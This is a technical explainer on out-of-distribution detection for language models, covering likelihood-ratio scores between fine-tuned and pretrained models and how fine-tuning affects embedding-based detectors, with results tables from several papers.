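Unlike a classifier, a generative language model assigns a probability to any text it is given. If a developer fine-tunes the model on film reviews, a recipe should be less probable under it than a review. By itself, this probability is a poor OOD score, and on some datasets OOD texts almost always get higher probabilities than in-distribution ones. Subtracting the text's log-probability under the pretrained model from its log-probability under the fine-tuned model gives a much better score.

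### How a language model assigns a probability to a text

An autoregressive model reads a text from left to right in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it applies softmax over its whole vocabulary to get a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a text x with tokens x_1 to x_T is the product of the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1}).

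If a model gives the four words of "the film was dull" the probabilities 0.05, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.01, the probability of the text is their product, 0.000003. Researchers call this probability, p(x), the likelihood of the text. It becomes too small to handle as texts get longer, so they use its natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum and is −12.7 here.

Fine-tuning on next-token prediction minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of this logarithm, so standard training code already computes the score. Many libraries report the average per token, and multiplying it by the number of tokens recovers the sum. The score suits generative models such as GPT-2 and Llama, but not RoBERTa, which learns to fill in masked words and does not define p(x) in this way.

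### Why likelihood alone fails

No factor in the product can exceed one, so a longer text nearly always has a lower likelihood. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested raw likelihood with 20 Newsgroups as the ID data and SST-2 as the OOD data. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, AUROC was 0.008, so a random film-review snippet had a higher likelihood than a random newsgroup post more than 99% of the time. The paper attributes this to length, as the posts are much longer than the snippets. (Its notation leaves it unclear whether the fine-tuned or the pretrained model supplied the raw likelihood, but length affects both.)

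Reversing the sign of the score would not solve the problem, because it would raise AUROC to 0.992 on SST-2 but lower it from 0.755 to 0.245 on IMDB, whose reviews are longer. The link between length and likelihood also appears within a single dataset. *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits* (2022) found that longer inputs had lower likelihoods in SPIDER, a set of questions paired with database queries.

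One way to correct for length is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the negative of this average. However, *LMD3* (2024) notes that perplexity generally falls as a text gets longer, because later tokens have more context and are easier to predict. Averaging can therefore favour long texts. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), which studies the length of generated outputs, also concludes that length normalisation only partly removes the bias. Perplexity has other weaknesses too. For summarisation and translation models, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found a large overlap between ID and OOD perplexities, which a later section discusses.

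Likelihood can fail to identify out-of-distribution data even when all inputs are the same size. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10 photos and tested it on pictures of house numbers. Each image consisted of 3,072 values. The model used an average of 3.46 bits per value to encode held-out CIFAR-10 photos but only 2.39 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the unfamiliar pictures had the advantage by an average of about 3,300 bits per image.

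The same reversal occurred when Nalisnick and colleagues trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and it occurred in two other types of generative model. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photos than to house numbers. For a simplified version of Glow, they showed that the means and variances of the pixel data, together with the model's curvature, could explain the difference in likelihoods.

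Zhang and colleagues describe their newsgroup result as the same paradox in language. The causes probably differ, since the images are all the same size and length therefore can't explain their reversal. But in both cases, the likelihood depends heavily on properties that have little to do with whether an input resembles the training data.

### Deriving the likelihood ratio

When the ID and OOD distributions, P_in and P_out, are both known, the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best possible score for a text x is the ratio P_in(x)/P_out(x). Accepting x adds P_in(x) to the share of ID texts accepted and P_out(x) to the share of OOD texts accepted. To accept 95% of ID texts and as few OOD texts as possible, a developer can therefore accept texts in order from the highest ratio to the lowest until the ID share reaches 95%.

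This amounts to putting a threshold on P_in(x) / P_out(x). According to the lemma, no other rule that accepts the same share of ID texts accepts fewer OOD texts.

The fine-tuned model can estimate P_in, but P_out is unknown. Using raw likelihood amounts to assuming that P_out is the same for every text, whether it is a sentence, a long post or a string of random characters. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is a bad assumption because coherent language makes up a tiny part of all possible strings, and OOD inputs will usually be coherent language. A pretrained model has learned from a very broad sample of such language, so they use it as a stand-in for P_out. After taking logarithms, the score is

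S_LR(x) = log p_ft(x) − log p_pre(x),

where p_ft is the fine-tuned model and p_pre the pretrained one. The paper writes the ratio the other way up, with the pretrained model on top, so its higher scores mean OOD.

Take a 12-token film review and an 11-token line from a recipe:

| Text | Log-likelihood, fine-tuned | Log-likelihood, pretrained | Likelihood ratio (log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review (ID) | −40 | −60 | +20 |
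| Recipe line (OOD) | −33 | −30 | −3 |

Both models assign the recipe line a higher likelihood than the review. Averaging the log-likelihood per token does not help, because the recipe's wording is more predictable, and the fine-tuned model gives it −3.0 per token against −3.3 for the review. The ratio of the fine-tuned model's likelihood to the pretrained model's correctly ranks the review higher, because fine-tuning made the review about 485 million times more probable and the recipe line about 20 times less probable.

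The log-likelihood ratio is a sum over tokens. Each token adds the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models. A token that both models predict equally well adds nothing, however common or rare it is. Length still has some effect. If each token of a typical review adds 0.5, a 200-token review scores 100 and a four-token review scores 2, so the short review is much closer to the threshold.

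If the fine-tuned model matched the ID distribution exactly, the average score of ID texts would be KL(p_ft‖p_pre), which cannot be negative. If the pretrained model matched the OOD distribution, the average score of OOD texts would be −KL(p_pre‖p_ft), which cannot be positive. A KL penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model near the pretrained one therefore tends to shrink the gap between these two averages, as a later section explains.

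The pretraining data probably include film reviews, so the pretrained model covers ID text as well as OOD text. In the ideal case this does no harm. Suppose p_pre is a mixture, π·P_in + (1 − π)·P_out, with π below 1, and write r for the true ratio P_in / P_out. Then

P_in / p_pre = r / (πr + 1 − π),

which increases whenever r does. The texts keep the same order, and AUROC does not change. A more serious problem arises when the real OOD inputs are unlike the pretraining text, because the pretrained model is then a poor stand-in for P_out.

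A developer has to run each input through both models and needs access to their token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned most of their models with LoRA, a method that leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. Turning off the added matrices recovers the pretrained model, so the developer doesn't need to store a second full copy. The threshold should come from held-out ID texts, because the fine-tuned model may have partly memorised its training texts and would give them unusually high scores.

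### Earlier choices for the second model

Likelihood ratios were used for out-of-distribution detection before large language models existed. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to detect DNA from bacteria that were absent from a classifier's training data. They found that the likelihood of a sequence depended strongly on its proportion of the bases G and C, which does not reliably identify a bacterial class. For the clothing and digit images, likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black pixels. Digit images have a lot of black background, which is easy to predict.

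Their solution splits each input into a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S, with p(x) = p(x_B)·p(x_S). They trained a second model on copies of the ID data in which they had randomly replaced some characters or pixel values, usually 10% to 20%. The changes destroy much of the meaningful structure but preserve the overall statistics. If both models predict the background equally well, p(x_B) cancels in the ratio of their likelihoods and only the semantic part remains.

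With clothing as ID and digits as OOD, AUROC rose from 0.09 to 0.99. On the DNA data it rose only from 0.63 to 0.76, though this was still the best of the methods they tested. They chose the amount of noise using a separate set of OOD examples, so the method did use some OOD data.

In *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019) extended the likelihood ratio to text. They trained one small LSTM language model on requests to a dialogue system and another on the same requests with about half of the words replaced at random. They sampled replacements from the vocabulary uniformly, in proportion to word frequency, or in proportion to its square root. They also created the ROSTD dataset by showing annotators examples of the known intents and asking them to write sensible sentences that fit none of those intents.

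The table gives AUROC for the plain likelihood and for the ratio with each type of noise. For SNIPS, intents covering at least 75% of the training examples count as in-distribution.

| ID data | Likelihood | Ratio, uniform noise | Ratio, frequency noise | Ratio, square-root noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.954 | 0.947 | 0.936 | 0.964 |
| SNIPS | 0.817 | 0.900 | 0.940 | 0.927 |

According to the paper's text, the ratio always beat likelihood alone, but on ROSTD two of the three noise types lowered AUROC, and all three raised FPR95, from 19% to between 20% and 42%. The benefit depended on how well the noisy requests represented the background.

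Gangal and colleagues got better results on ROSTD by using the intent labels. They trained a generative classifier, which models p(x | y), the probability of a request given its intent, and computed p(x) as Σ_y p(x | y)·p(y). This raised AUROC to 0.974, or to 0.982 when they divided p(x) by the likelihood under the square-root background model.

Using a pretrained model for the comparison removes the need to design noise. *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2022) compared a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned GPT-2 with its likelihood under the pretrained version. This likelihood ratio did worse than the paper's own method, which combines unsupervised clustering with contrastive learning, a kind of training that moves the embeddings of similar texts closer together and those of other texts farther apart.

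Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to GPT-2, which is very small by current standards and was trained on far less text. A small pretrained model could plausibly be poor at estimating how likely a text is in general language. Their own experiments used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, with no labels for the ID data. Yang and colleagues describe the method in their 2026 survey but do not test it on newer models.

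### Results on far and near OOD

To test far-OOD detection, Zhang and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups as the ID data and followed the experimental setup of Uppaal and colleagues. On SST-2, RTE and IMDB, the likelihood ratio's AUROC rounded to 1.000 with both Llama models and was at least 0.995 with Mistral. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008 on SST-2.

These datasets leave little room for improvement, because a distance computed from the embeddings of a pretrained RoBERTa, without fine-tuning, had already reached 1.000 on SST-2 and RTE and 0.990 on IMDB. The ratio did improve on detectors based on fine-tuned RoBERTa models, which scored between 0.92 and 0.98 on the three datasets.

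The near-OOD tests are more informative. Zhang and colleagues used the same data splits to rerun earlier methods, including the contrastive method of Jin and colleagues and the Mahalanobis detector of Podolskiy and colleagues, which uses intent labels. The table shows AUROC, and both likelihood scores come from Llama-7B.

| ID data | Raw likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Contrastive method | Mahalanobis, with labels |
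|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.902 | 0.982 |

The ratio was the best method without labels on all three datasets, though its lead over the contrastive method was small on ROSTD and CLINC150. Its lead over Mahalanobis distance on SNIPS may depend on which intents were held out. Zhang and colleagues held out only one pair, requests for the weather and restaurant bookings, and earlier SNIPS results varied a great deal with the choice of held-out intents.

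On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis detector did much better than the ratio, with an FPR95 of 9% against 38%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels are more useful there because the dataset has 150 known intents, compared with 5 in their SNIPS split and about a dozen in ROSTD. This is plausible, since the likelihood model treats all 150 intents as a single body of text, but three datasets are too few to confirm it. Kamoi and Kobayashi found with images that the Mahalanobis score itself worked nearly as well without labels, so the labels may help mainly by shaping the embeddings during fine-tuning.

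The results only weakly support the explanation based on model size. The Llama ratios beat the contrastive method that had beaten the GPT-2 ratio, but the comparison does not include a GPT-2 ratio on the same splits. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters changed little. AUROC stayed at 0.994 on ROSTD, rose from 0.993 to 0.995 on SNIPS and fell from 0.917 to 0.915 on CLINC150. Any large benefit from scale would therefore have to come between the size of GPT-2 and 7 billion parameters.

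### Spam that does not look like ordinary language

Spam detection tests the assumption that OOD inputs resemble the pretraining text. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on legitimate messages only and treated spam as OOD. They then replaced the pretrained model in the likelihood ratio with a model fine-tuned on spam, which gives a much more direct estimate of P_out. The table shows AUROC.

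| Dataset | Raw likelihood | Ratio to pretrained model | Ratio to model fine-tuned on spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingSpam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |

Without spam data, the ratio was far better than raw likelihood on LingSpam and Enron, but raw likelihood was clearly better on SMS. The paper's explanation is that SMS spam often contains deliberate misspellings to evade filters, so it does not look like the natural language that the pretrained model represents.

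Suppose a message contains "pr1ze" instead of "prize", which lowers its log-likelihood by 7 under both models. The drop makes the message easier to detect by raw likelihood but cancels out in the ratio. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for why raw likelihood did better than the ratio on SpamAssassin, where many messages contain email headers and other structured data. Raw likelihood's AUROC was only slightly higher, but its FPR95 was 10%, compared with 30% for the ratio.

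They did not test the explanation directly, as they could have by correcting the misspellings, for example. Length could also contribute, since raw likelihood would detect spam better if spam texts were longer than ordinary ones. With the larger Llama-13B, the ratio's AUROC on SMS fell to 0.810.

In the last column, where the second model was trained on real spam, AUROC reached at least 0.998 on every dataset, which fits the Neyman–Pearson argument well. But the task is then no longer detection without OOD examples, and ordinary classifiers trained on both kinds of message did about as well. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached at least 0.997 on all four datasets.

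### Four ratios for question answering

A question can be too short to show clearly whether it belongs to a model's domain, but the model's answer may be more revealing. Zhang and colleagues asked MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics problems, whether there are nuclear power plants in the US. It calculated that 60% of the 50 states have them, multiplied back to get 30 states, and gave "30" as its final answer. They therefore had the fine-tuned model generate an answer a to each question q and compared four scores:

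- The question ratio, log p_ft(q) − log p_pre(q), does not use the answer.
- The answer ratio, log p_ft(a) − log p_pre(a), treats the answer as a separate text, without the question before it.
- The pair ratio, log p_ft(q, a) − log p_pre(q, a), scores the question and answer as one text.
- The conditional ratio, log p_ft(a | q) − log p_pre(a | q), scores the answer with the question as context. It equals the pair ratio minus the question ratio.

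They applied these to MetaMath and to Llama 2 models adapted to law and medicine. The table gives AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter models, with SQuAD 2.0, a set of general reading-comprehension questions, as the OOD data. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, CaseHOLD contains legal questions, and PubMedQA contains medical questions. Bold marks the best score in each row.

| ID data | Question | Answer | Pair | Answer given question |
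|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.112 | 0.546 | 0.536 | **0.688** |
| MATH | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | **0.739** |
| CaseHOLD | 0.246 | **0.908** | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| PubMedQA | **0.902** | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |

The best score depends on the ID data. The conditional ratio performs best for mathematics, the answer ratio for law and the question ratio for medicine. The same is true when the OOD inputs come from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The paper nevertheless describes the answer ratio as consistently the best, with every AUROC above 0.5. The full results also include an AUROC of 0.496 for this ratio, with the 13-billion-parameter MetaMath on GSM8K and SQuAD.

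The answer ratio has the best worst-case AUROC, 0.496, compared with 0.20 for the pair ratio, 0.05 for the question ratio and 0.005 for the conditional ratio. A developer with no OOD questions for testing might reasonably prefer it for this reason, although a detector that sometimes does no better than guessing offers little protection.

The question ratios may be low partly because developers often compute the loss only on the answers when they fine-tune models to answer questions. Training then doesn't directly make ID questions more probable, so the fine-tuned model's probability for a question is a poor estimate of P_in, and the derivation of the ratio no longer applies.

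## How fine-tuning changes embeddings and detection

Fine-tuning rearranges the embeddings that distance-based detectors use. In classifiers of RoBERTa's size, it generally makes these detectors better at recognising new classes from a familiar domain but worse at recognising text from other domains. Developers rarely know which kind of unfamiliar text users will send, so they need a way to keep both abilities.

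### From one cluster per domain to one per class

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa gives positive and negative film reviews similar embeddings, because the reviews share a vocabulary and style. The whole domain forms one tight cluster, and the embedding of a recipe falls outside it. Fine-tuning on sentiment labels splits this cluster into a positive one and a negative one, which the classifier head can easily separate.

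Uppaal and colleagues measured the change with two angles. Dispersion is the average angle between the mean embeddings of different classes. Compactness is the average angle between an embedding and the mean of its own class, so a smaller angle means a tighter cluster. The table compares the pretrained model with one fine-tuned for one epoch (one pass through the training data).

| ID data | Dispersion, pretrained | Dispersion, fine-tuned | Compactness, pretrained | Compactness, fine-tuned |
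|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.6° | 87.0° | 6.1° | 21.8° |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.5° | 91.0° | 4.3° | 19.6° |
| NewsCategory | 3.1° | 88.7° | 9.2° | 33.9° |

In the pretrained model, an IMDB review lies about 6° from the mean of its class, but the two class means are less than 1° apart, so the classes overlap almost completely. After one epoch of fine-tuning, the class means are nearly at right angles. Each class now forms a cluster that is wider than the single cluster they shared before, but narrow compared with the gap between them. After nine more epochs, the class means are 130° apart and the angle between a review and its class mean has fallen to 14.3°.

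The small angles in the pretrained model don't prove that it separates film reviews from other text, because pretrained RoBERTa gives almost all sentences similar directions. Liu and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between RoBERTa-large embeddings of requests in CLINC150, or an angle of about 2.4°. A recipe could also lie only a few degrees from the film reviews. A detector can still detect the recipe if the reviews are closer to one another than to it. Mahalanobis distance helps because it magnifies small deviations in directions where the reviews hardly vary.

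### Other domains and unseen classes

To find out how this change affects detection, Uppaal and colleagues compared a frozen RoBERTa-base, whose pretrained weights they left unchanged, with versions fine-tuned for ten epochs in three ways:

- Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss.
- Task-adaptive pretraining first trains the model for three epochs to fill in masked words in the ID texts, without labels, and then applies cross-entropy.
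- Supervised contrastive training adds a contrastive term to cross-entropy and treats texts of the same class as similar. A later section covers such terms.

The detectors used the embedding of the start-of-text token. The frozen detector doesn't train the model on in-distribution examples, but it still needs them because it measures distance from their embeddings. Most results come from single runs. On two dataset pairs, averages over three runs showed no significant difference.

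The table shows AUROC for three dataset pairs. For the last pair, the researchers divided the topics of NewsCategory, a collection of news articles, into an ID group and an OOD group, keeping similar topics such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" together.

| ID and OOD data | Score | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | Mahalanobis | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.919 | 0.952 |
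| IMDB, SST-2 | Mahalanobis | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.877 | 0.865 |
| NewsCategory, unseen topics | Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.887 | 0.875 | 0.877 |
| NewsCategory, unseen topics | k-NN | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.918 | 0.925 |

The frozen model detected OOD texts better than the fine-tuned models on the first two pairs, where the OOD texts came from another dataset. With 20 Newsgroups as ID and RTE as OOD, its FPR95 was 0%, compared with 24.8% for the best fine-tuned model. The difference was larger for IMDB and SST-2, a background shift, where FPR95 was 0.4% for the frozen model and between 62% and 80% for the fine-tuned models.

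The order reversed for unseen news topics. The frozen model's Mahalanobis score was barely better than guessing, and every fine-tuned model beat the frozen model with both scores. With k-NN, fine-tuning lowered FPR95 from 85% to about 50%, so the detector still accepted roughly half of the OOD articles.

Uppaal and colleagues attribute both results to how the embeddings cluster. In the frozen model, articles on ID and OOD topics overlap in a single domain cluster. OOD articles were on average only 0.14° farther from the nearest class mean than ID articles, and one epoch of cross-entropy training widened this difference to 12.2°. Text from another domain lies outside the domain cluster at first, but after fine-tuning it tends to lie between the class clusters it most resembles, where it is harder to distinguish from ID text.

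Results with the k-NN score fit this account. On 20 Newsgroups, detection with the fine-tuned models stayed strong until k reached the size of a class, about 400 to 600 texts. At larger k, the k-th neighbour of an ID text lies in another class's cluster, so ID texts also appear far from their neighbours. Detection with the frozen model, which has no class clusters, stayed strong at larger k.

However, the cluster account doesn't fully explain the decline on other domains. Between the first and tenth epochs of cross-entropy training on IMDB, the average difference in angle between SST-2 and IMDB texts grew from 8.4° to 15.8°, yet Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 0.951 to 0.893. The average can grow because some OOD texts move far away while others move into the ID clusters. Tight class clusters also don't always harm detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection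 and Transfer Learning* (2025) associates tighter clusters with better OOD detection in image models.

### The same trade-off on eight benchmarks

In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested four background shifts and four semantic shifts. They also used RoBERTa-base and averaged every result over five runs. The background shifts paired two sentiment datasets with each other, and a toxicity dataset of tweets with one of Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw). The table gives FPR95 for the Mahalanobis score.

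| Shift | ID data | OOD data | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | SST-2 | IMDB | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Background | IMDB | SST-2 | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Background | Twitter | Jigsaw | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| Background | Jigsaw | Twitter | 73.7% | 96.3% |
| Semantic | NewsCategory | unseen topics | 90.1% | 58.2% |
| Semantic | AG News | unseen topics | 87.6% | 64.1% |
| Semantic | ROSTD | unknown intents | 31.3% | 1.1% |
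| Semantic | CLINC150 | unknown intents | 73.3% | 12.3% |

Fine-tuning made detection worse on all four background shifts and better on all four semantic shifts. It raised average FPR95 from 29.9% to 81.0% under background shift and lowered it from 70.7% to 33.9% under semantic shift. The k-NN score gave similar averages, so the pattern does not depend on the Gaussian assumption behind Mahalanobis distance.

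The size of the effect varied a lot across datasets. The frozen detector was almost perfect on the sentiment pairs, but it accepted 74% of tweets when Jigsaw comments were the ID data. News topics remained difficult with either model.

Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. Under background shift, the frozen RoBERTa-large was a worse detector than the smaller RoBERTa-base, with an FPR95 of 58.7%, about twice as high. Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large raised its FPR95 further, to 83.3%.

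Some of the frozen model's weakness on new classes comes from the choice of embedding. When Chen and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens in the first and last layers, the frozen model's FPR95 fell from 70.7% to 47.5% under semantic shift but rose from 29.9% to 36.0% under background shift. The fine-tuned model still did better on semantic shift and worse on background shift, but by smaller margins.

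Detectors can also miss shifts that make a classifier less accurate. *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that classify computer programs, including RoBERTa and several models pretrained on code. A change in the programs' syntactic structure cut accuracy by 12.6% to 15.7%, but every detector had an AUROC below 59%. The study did not compare detection before and after fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning hid the shift.

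### Sentence length and word order

Chen and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning removes information that background-shift detection relies on. Pretrained embeddings contain general properties of a text, such as its length and word order. A sentiment classifier hardly needs them, but a detector may. SST-2 snippets average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews 230, so length alone would separate most of the two datasets. (A later section discusses length as a shortcut in benchmarks.)

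They tested this idea with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of a text from its embedding. If a probe does well, the embeddings contain the property in a form that a simple classifier can use. The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on SST-2 and save copies of the model along the way.
2. For each copy, train one probe to predict sentence length and another to recognise sentences in which two neighbouring words have swapped places. Each probe had 100,000 training sentences.
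3. Compare the probes' accuracy with the copy's accuracy on sentiment and its AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews as OOD.

As fine-tuning went on, sentiment accuracy tended to rise, while the accuracy of both probes and the AUROC for IMDB gradually fell. Chen and colleagues observed similar trends on their other background-shift datasets.

This correlation doesn't establish that losing information about length made detection worse. Any two quantities that decline steadily during training will be correlated. The class clusters form during the same epochs, and they might reduce AUROC even if the embeddings kept all the information about length. A probe can show that length has become harder to read from the embeddings, but not that the detector was using it.

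A more direct test would shorten the IMDB reviews to about 19 tokens and check whether the frozen model still detects them. Another would remove the directions that encode length from the frozen embeddings and measure how far AUROC falls. Chen and colleagues tried training methods that keep more of the pretrained features (covered in a later section), and detection improved moderately. This somewhat supports their explanation, but those methods also change other aspects of the embeddings.

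The explanation also fits Zhan and colleagues' finding that the middle layers of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large detected newsgroup posts better than its last layer.

### Stopping early

If detection gets worse during fine-tuning, a developer can train for fewer epochs. Uppaal and colleagues recorded accuracy and detection after every epoch. The table shows their results for task-adaptive pretraining. The epochs are those of the classification stage, and the AUROC is for the Mahalanobis score.

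| ID and OOD data | Accuracy, 1 epoch | Accuracy, 10 epochs | AUROC, 1 epoch | AUROC, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 80.7% | 86.1% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 96.6% | 87.7% |
| NewsCategory, unseen topics | 75.6% | 89.0% | 83.2% | 87.5% |

On IMDB, stopping fine-tuning nine epochs early would have lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points and kept FPR95 at 17% instead of 68%. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping early would lower accuracy by more than five points and improve AUROC by less than four. On NewsCategory, stopping after one epoch would make both accuracy and detection worse.

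These results suggest stopping fine-tuning once accuracy on held-out ID data levels off, which a developer can check without OOD examples. However, early stopping recovers only part of the lost detection performance. After a single epoch, FPR95 on IMDB was already 17%, compared with 0.4% for the frozen model.

The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the detection score. On 20 Newsgroups and RTE, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability rose from 76% to 83% over ten epochs of cross-entropy training. The AUROC of distance-based scores fell over the same period but remained much higher.

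### Training only the classifier head

Linear probing trains a new classifier head and leaves the pretrained weights unchanged. The embeddings stay the same, so a distance-based detector performs exactly as it does with the frozen model. It is still good at detecting inputs from other domains but weak at detecting new classes.

The main drawback of training only a linear probe is lower accuracy. On 20 Newsgroups, the best probe that Uppaal and colleagues trained reached about 61% after 100 epochs, while full fine-tuning reached 86% after ten. The layers below the probe are frozen, so it has to separate 20 topics whose embeddings lie within a few degrees of one another.

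Scores based on the head's outputs can also perform worse. In *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2023) tested six GPT-style models on intent classification with the energy score. With GPT-J, the largest model, linear probing gave an AUROC of 91.9% on CLINC150, against 98.4% for full fine-tuning. On held-out intents from Banking77, a set of banking requests, linear probing gave 89.1% and full fine-tuning 93.7%. The gap on CLINC150 was wider for the smallest GPT-2, which scored 83.0% with linear probing and 96.8% with full fine-tuning.

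A developer can use a fully fine-tuned model to assign the label and a frozen one to compute the OOD score. This keeps the accuracy of full fine-tuning, but the detector will still miss many new classes.

### Combining scores from both models

GNOME, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, computes a distance in both models and averages the two. Write D_pre(x) for the smallest squared Mahalanobis distance from input x to a class mean in the pretrained model, and D_ft(x) for the same quantity in the fine-tuned model. The score is

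S_GNOME(x) = − ½ · [ (D_pre(x) − μ_pre)/σ_pre + (D_ft(x) − μ_ft)/σ_ft ],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on held-out ID texts. An ID text with average distances scores 0, and a text that is unusually far away in either model tends to score lower.

The normalisation matters because the two distances can have very different scales. Suppose ID distances average 700 with a standard deviation of 40 in the pretrained model, and 800 with a standard deviation of 400 in the fine-tuned one. A short snippet sent to a classifier for long film reviews has a distance of 900 in the pretrained model and 720 in the fine-tuned one. These are 5 standard deviations above average and 0.2 below, so its score is −½ · (5 − 0.2) = −2.4, which is clearly low. The plain sum of the distances would be only 120 above average, well within the fine-tuned model's ordinary variation.

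The table gives average FPR95 on the four background shifts and the four semantic shifts.

| Detector | Background shift | Semantic shift | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, frozen | 29.9% | 70.7% | 50.3% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% | 57.4% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% | 36.5% |
| GNOME without normalisation | 44.0% | 33.3% | 38.7% |

GNOME came fairly close to the better of the two models under each kind of shift. Its overall average was about 8 points lower than the best earlier method compared, which fine-tunes the model with a contrastive loss. In a separate test with OOD texts from other tasks, where both kinds of shift occur together, GNOME's FPR95 was 13.0%, compared with 17.9% for the frozen model alone.

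GNOME did poorly in some settings, which its average results don't show. It accepted 86% of tweets when Jigsaw was the ID data, and more than 60% of the unseen topics in both news datasets. Neither model detected these inputs well, so averaging their scores could not help much. With BERT-base, GNOME had an FPR95 of 65% under background shift, slightly worse than the frozen model's 61%.

GNOME requires the developer to run every input through a second model, which roughly doubles the computation, and to store a second set of class means and a second covariance matrix. It doesn't change the classifier, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. As with the likelihood ratio, a developer who fine-tuned with LoRA doesn't need a second copy of the weights.

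Extra computation does not explain the improvement. When Chen and colleagues combined the Mahalanobis scores of two fine-tuned models, which takes as much computation as GNOME, the average FPR95 over the eight benchmarks was 56.1%. Using five fine-tuned models lowered it only to 55.4%. The models had all gone through the same kind of fine-tuning, so they probably shared the same weakness on background shifts.

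Chen and colleagues give the two distances equal weight because choosing other weights would require OOD examples. A developer who expects mostly new intents could reasonably give more weight to the fine-tuned model.

### Larger models

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and fine-tuned the smallest. They used LoRA to train it to write the label's name after the input, instead of adding a classifier head. They call this method generative fine-tuning. The table shows AUROC for the Mahalanobis score. In each of the two CLINC150 domains, half of the intents were ID and the other half OOD.

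| ID data | Type of OOD data | 7B, frozen | 7B, fine-tuned | 65B, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | far | 0.997 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| SST-2 | far | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| CLINC150, banking | near | 0.896 | 0.958 | 0.951 |
| CLINC150, travel | near | 0.895 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

Generative fine-tuning improved detection of new intents but barely changed far-OOD detection. The frozen 65-billion-parameter model did nearly as well as the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter one on new intents. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached only 0.821 on the banking intents.

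The training method seems to matter as well as model size. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on SST-2 with a classifier head, every detector did worse than after generative fine-tuning, especially the distance-based ones. Zhan and colleagues' LLaMA-2-7B classifier fits this pattern, with a Mahalanobis score that did slightly worse than guessing on SST-2. Liu and colleagues suggest that generative fine-tuning is closer to the pretraining objective. In their plots, the ID texts still formed class clusters, but the OOD texts remained separate.

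Liu and colleagues did not test a pure background shift, on which fine-tuned RoBERTa had done worst. Their far-OOD datasets differed from the ID data in both task and subject, and they excluded IMDB when SST-2 was the ID set.

Cho and colleagues' results with GPT-J suggest that updating only a small share of the weights need not hurt detection of new classes. On Banking77, the energy score had an AUROC of 94.7% to 95.8% with LoRA, depending on how many parameters were trained, and 93.7% with full fine-tuning. Their benchmarks did not include background shift either.

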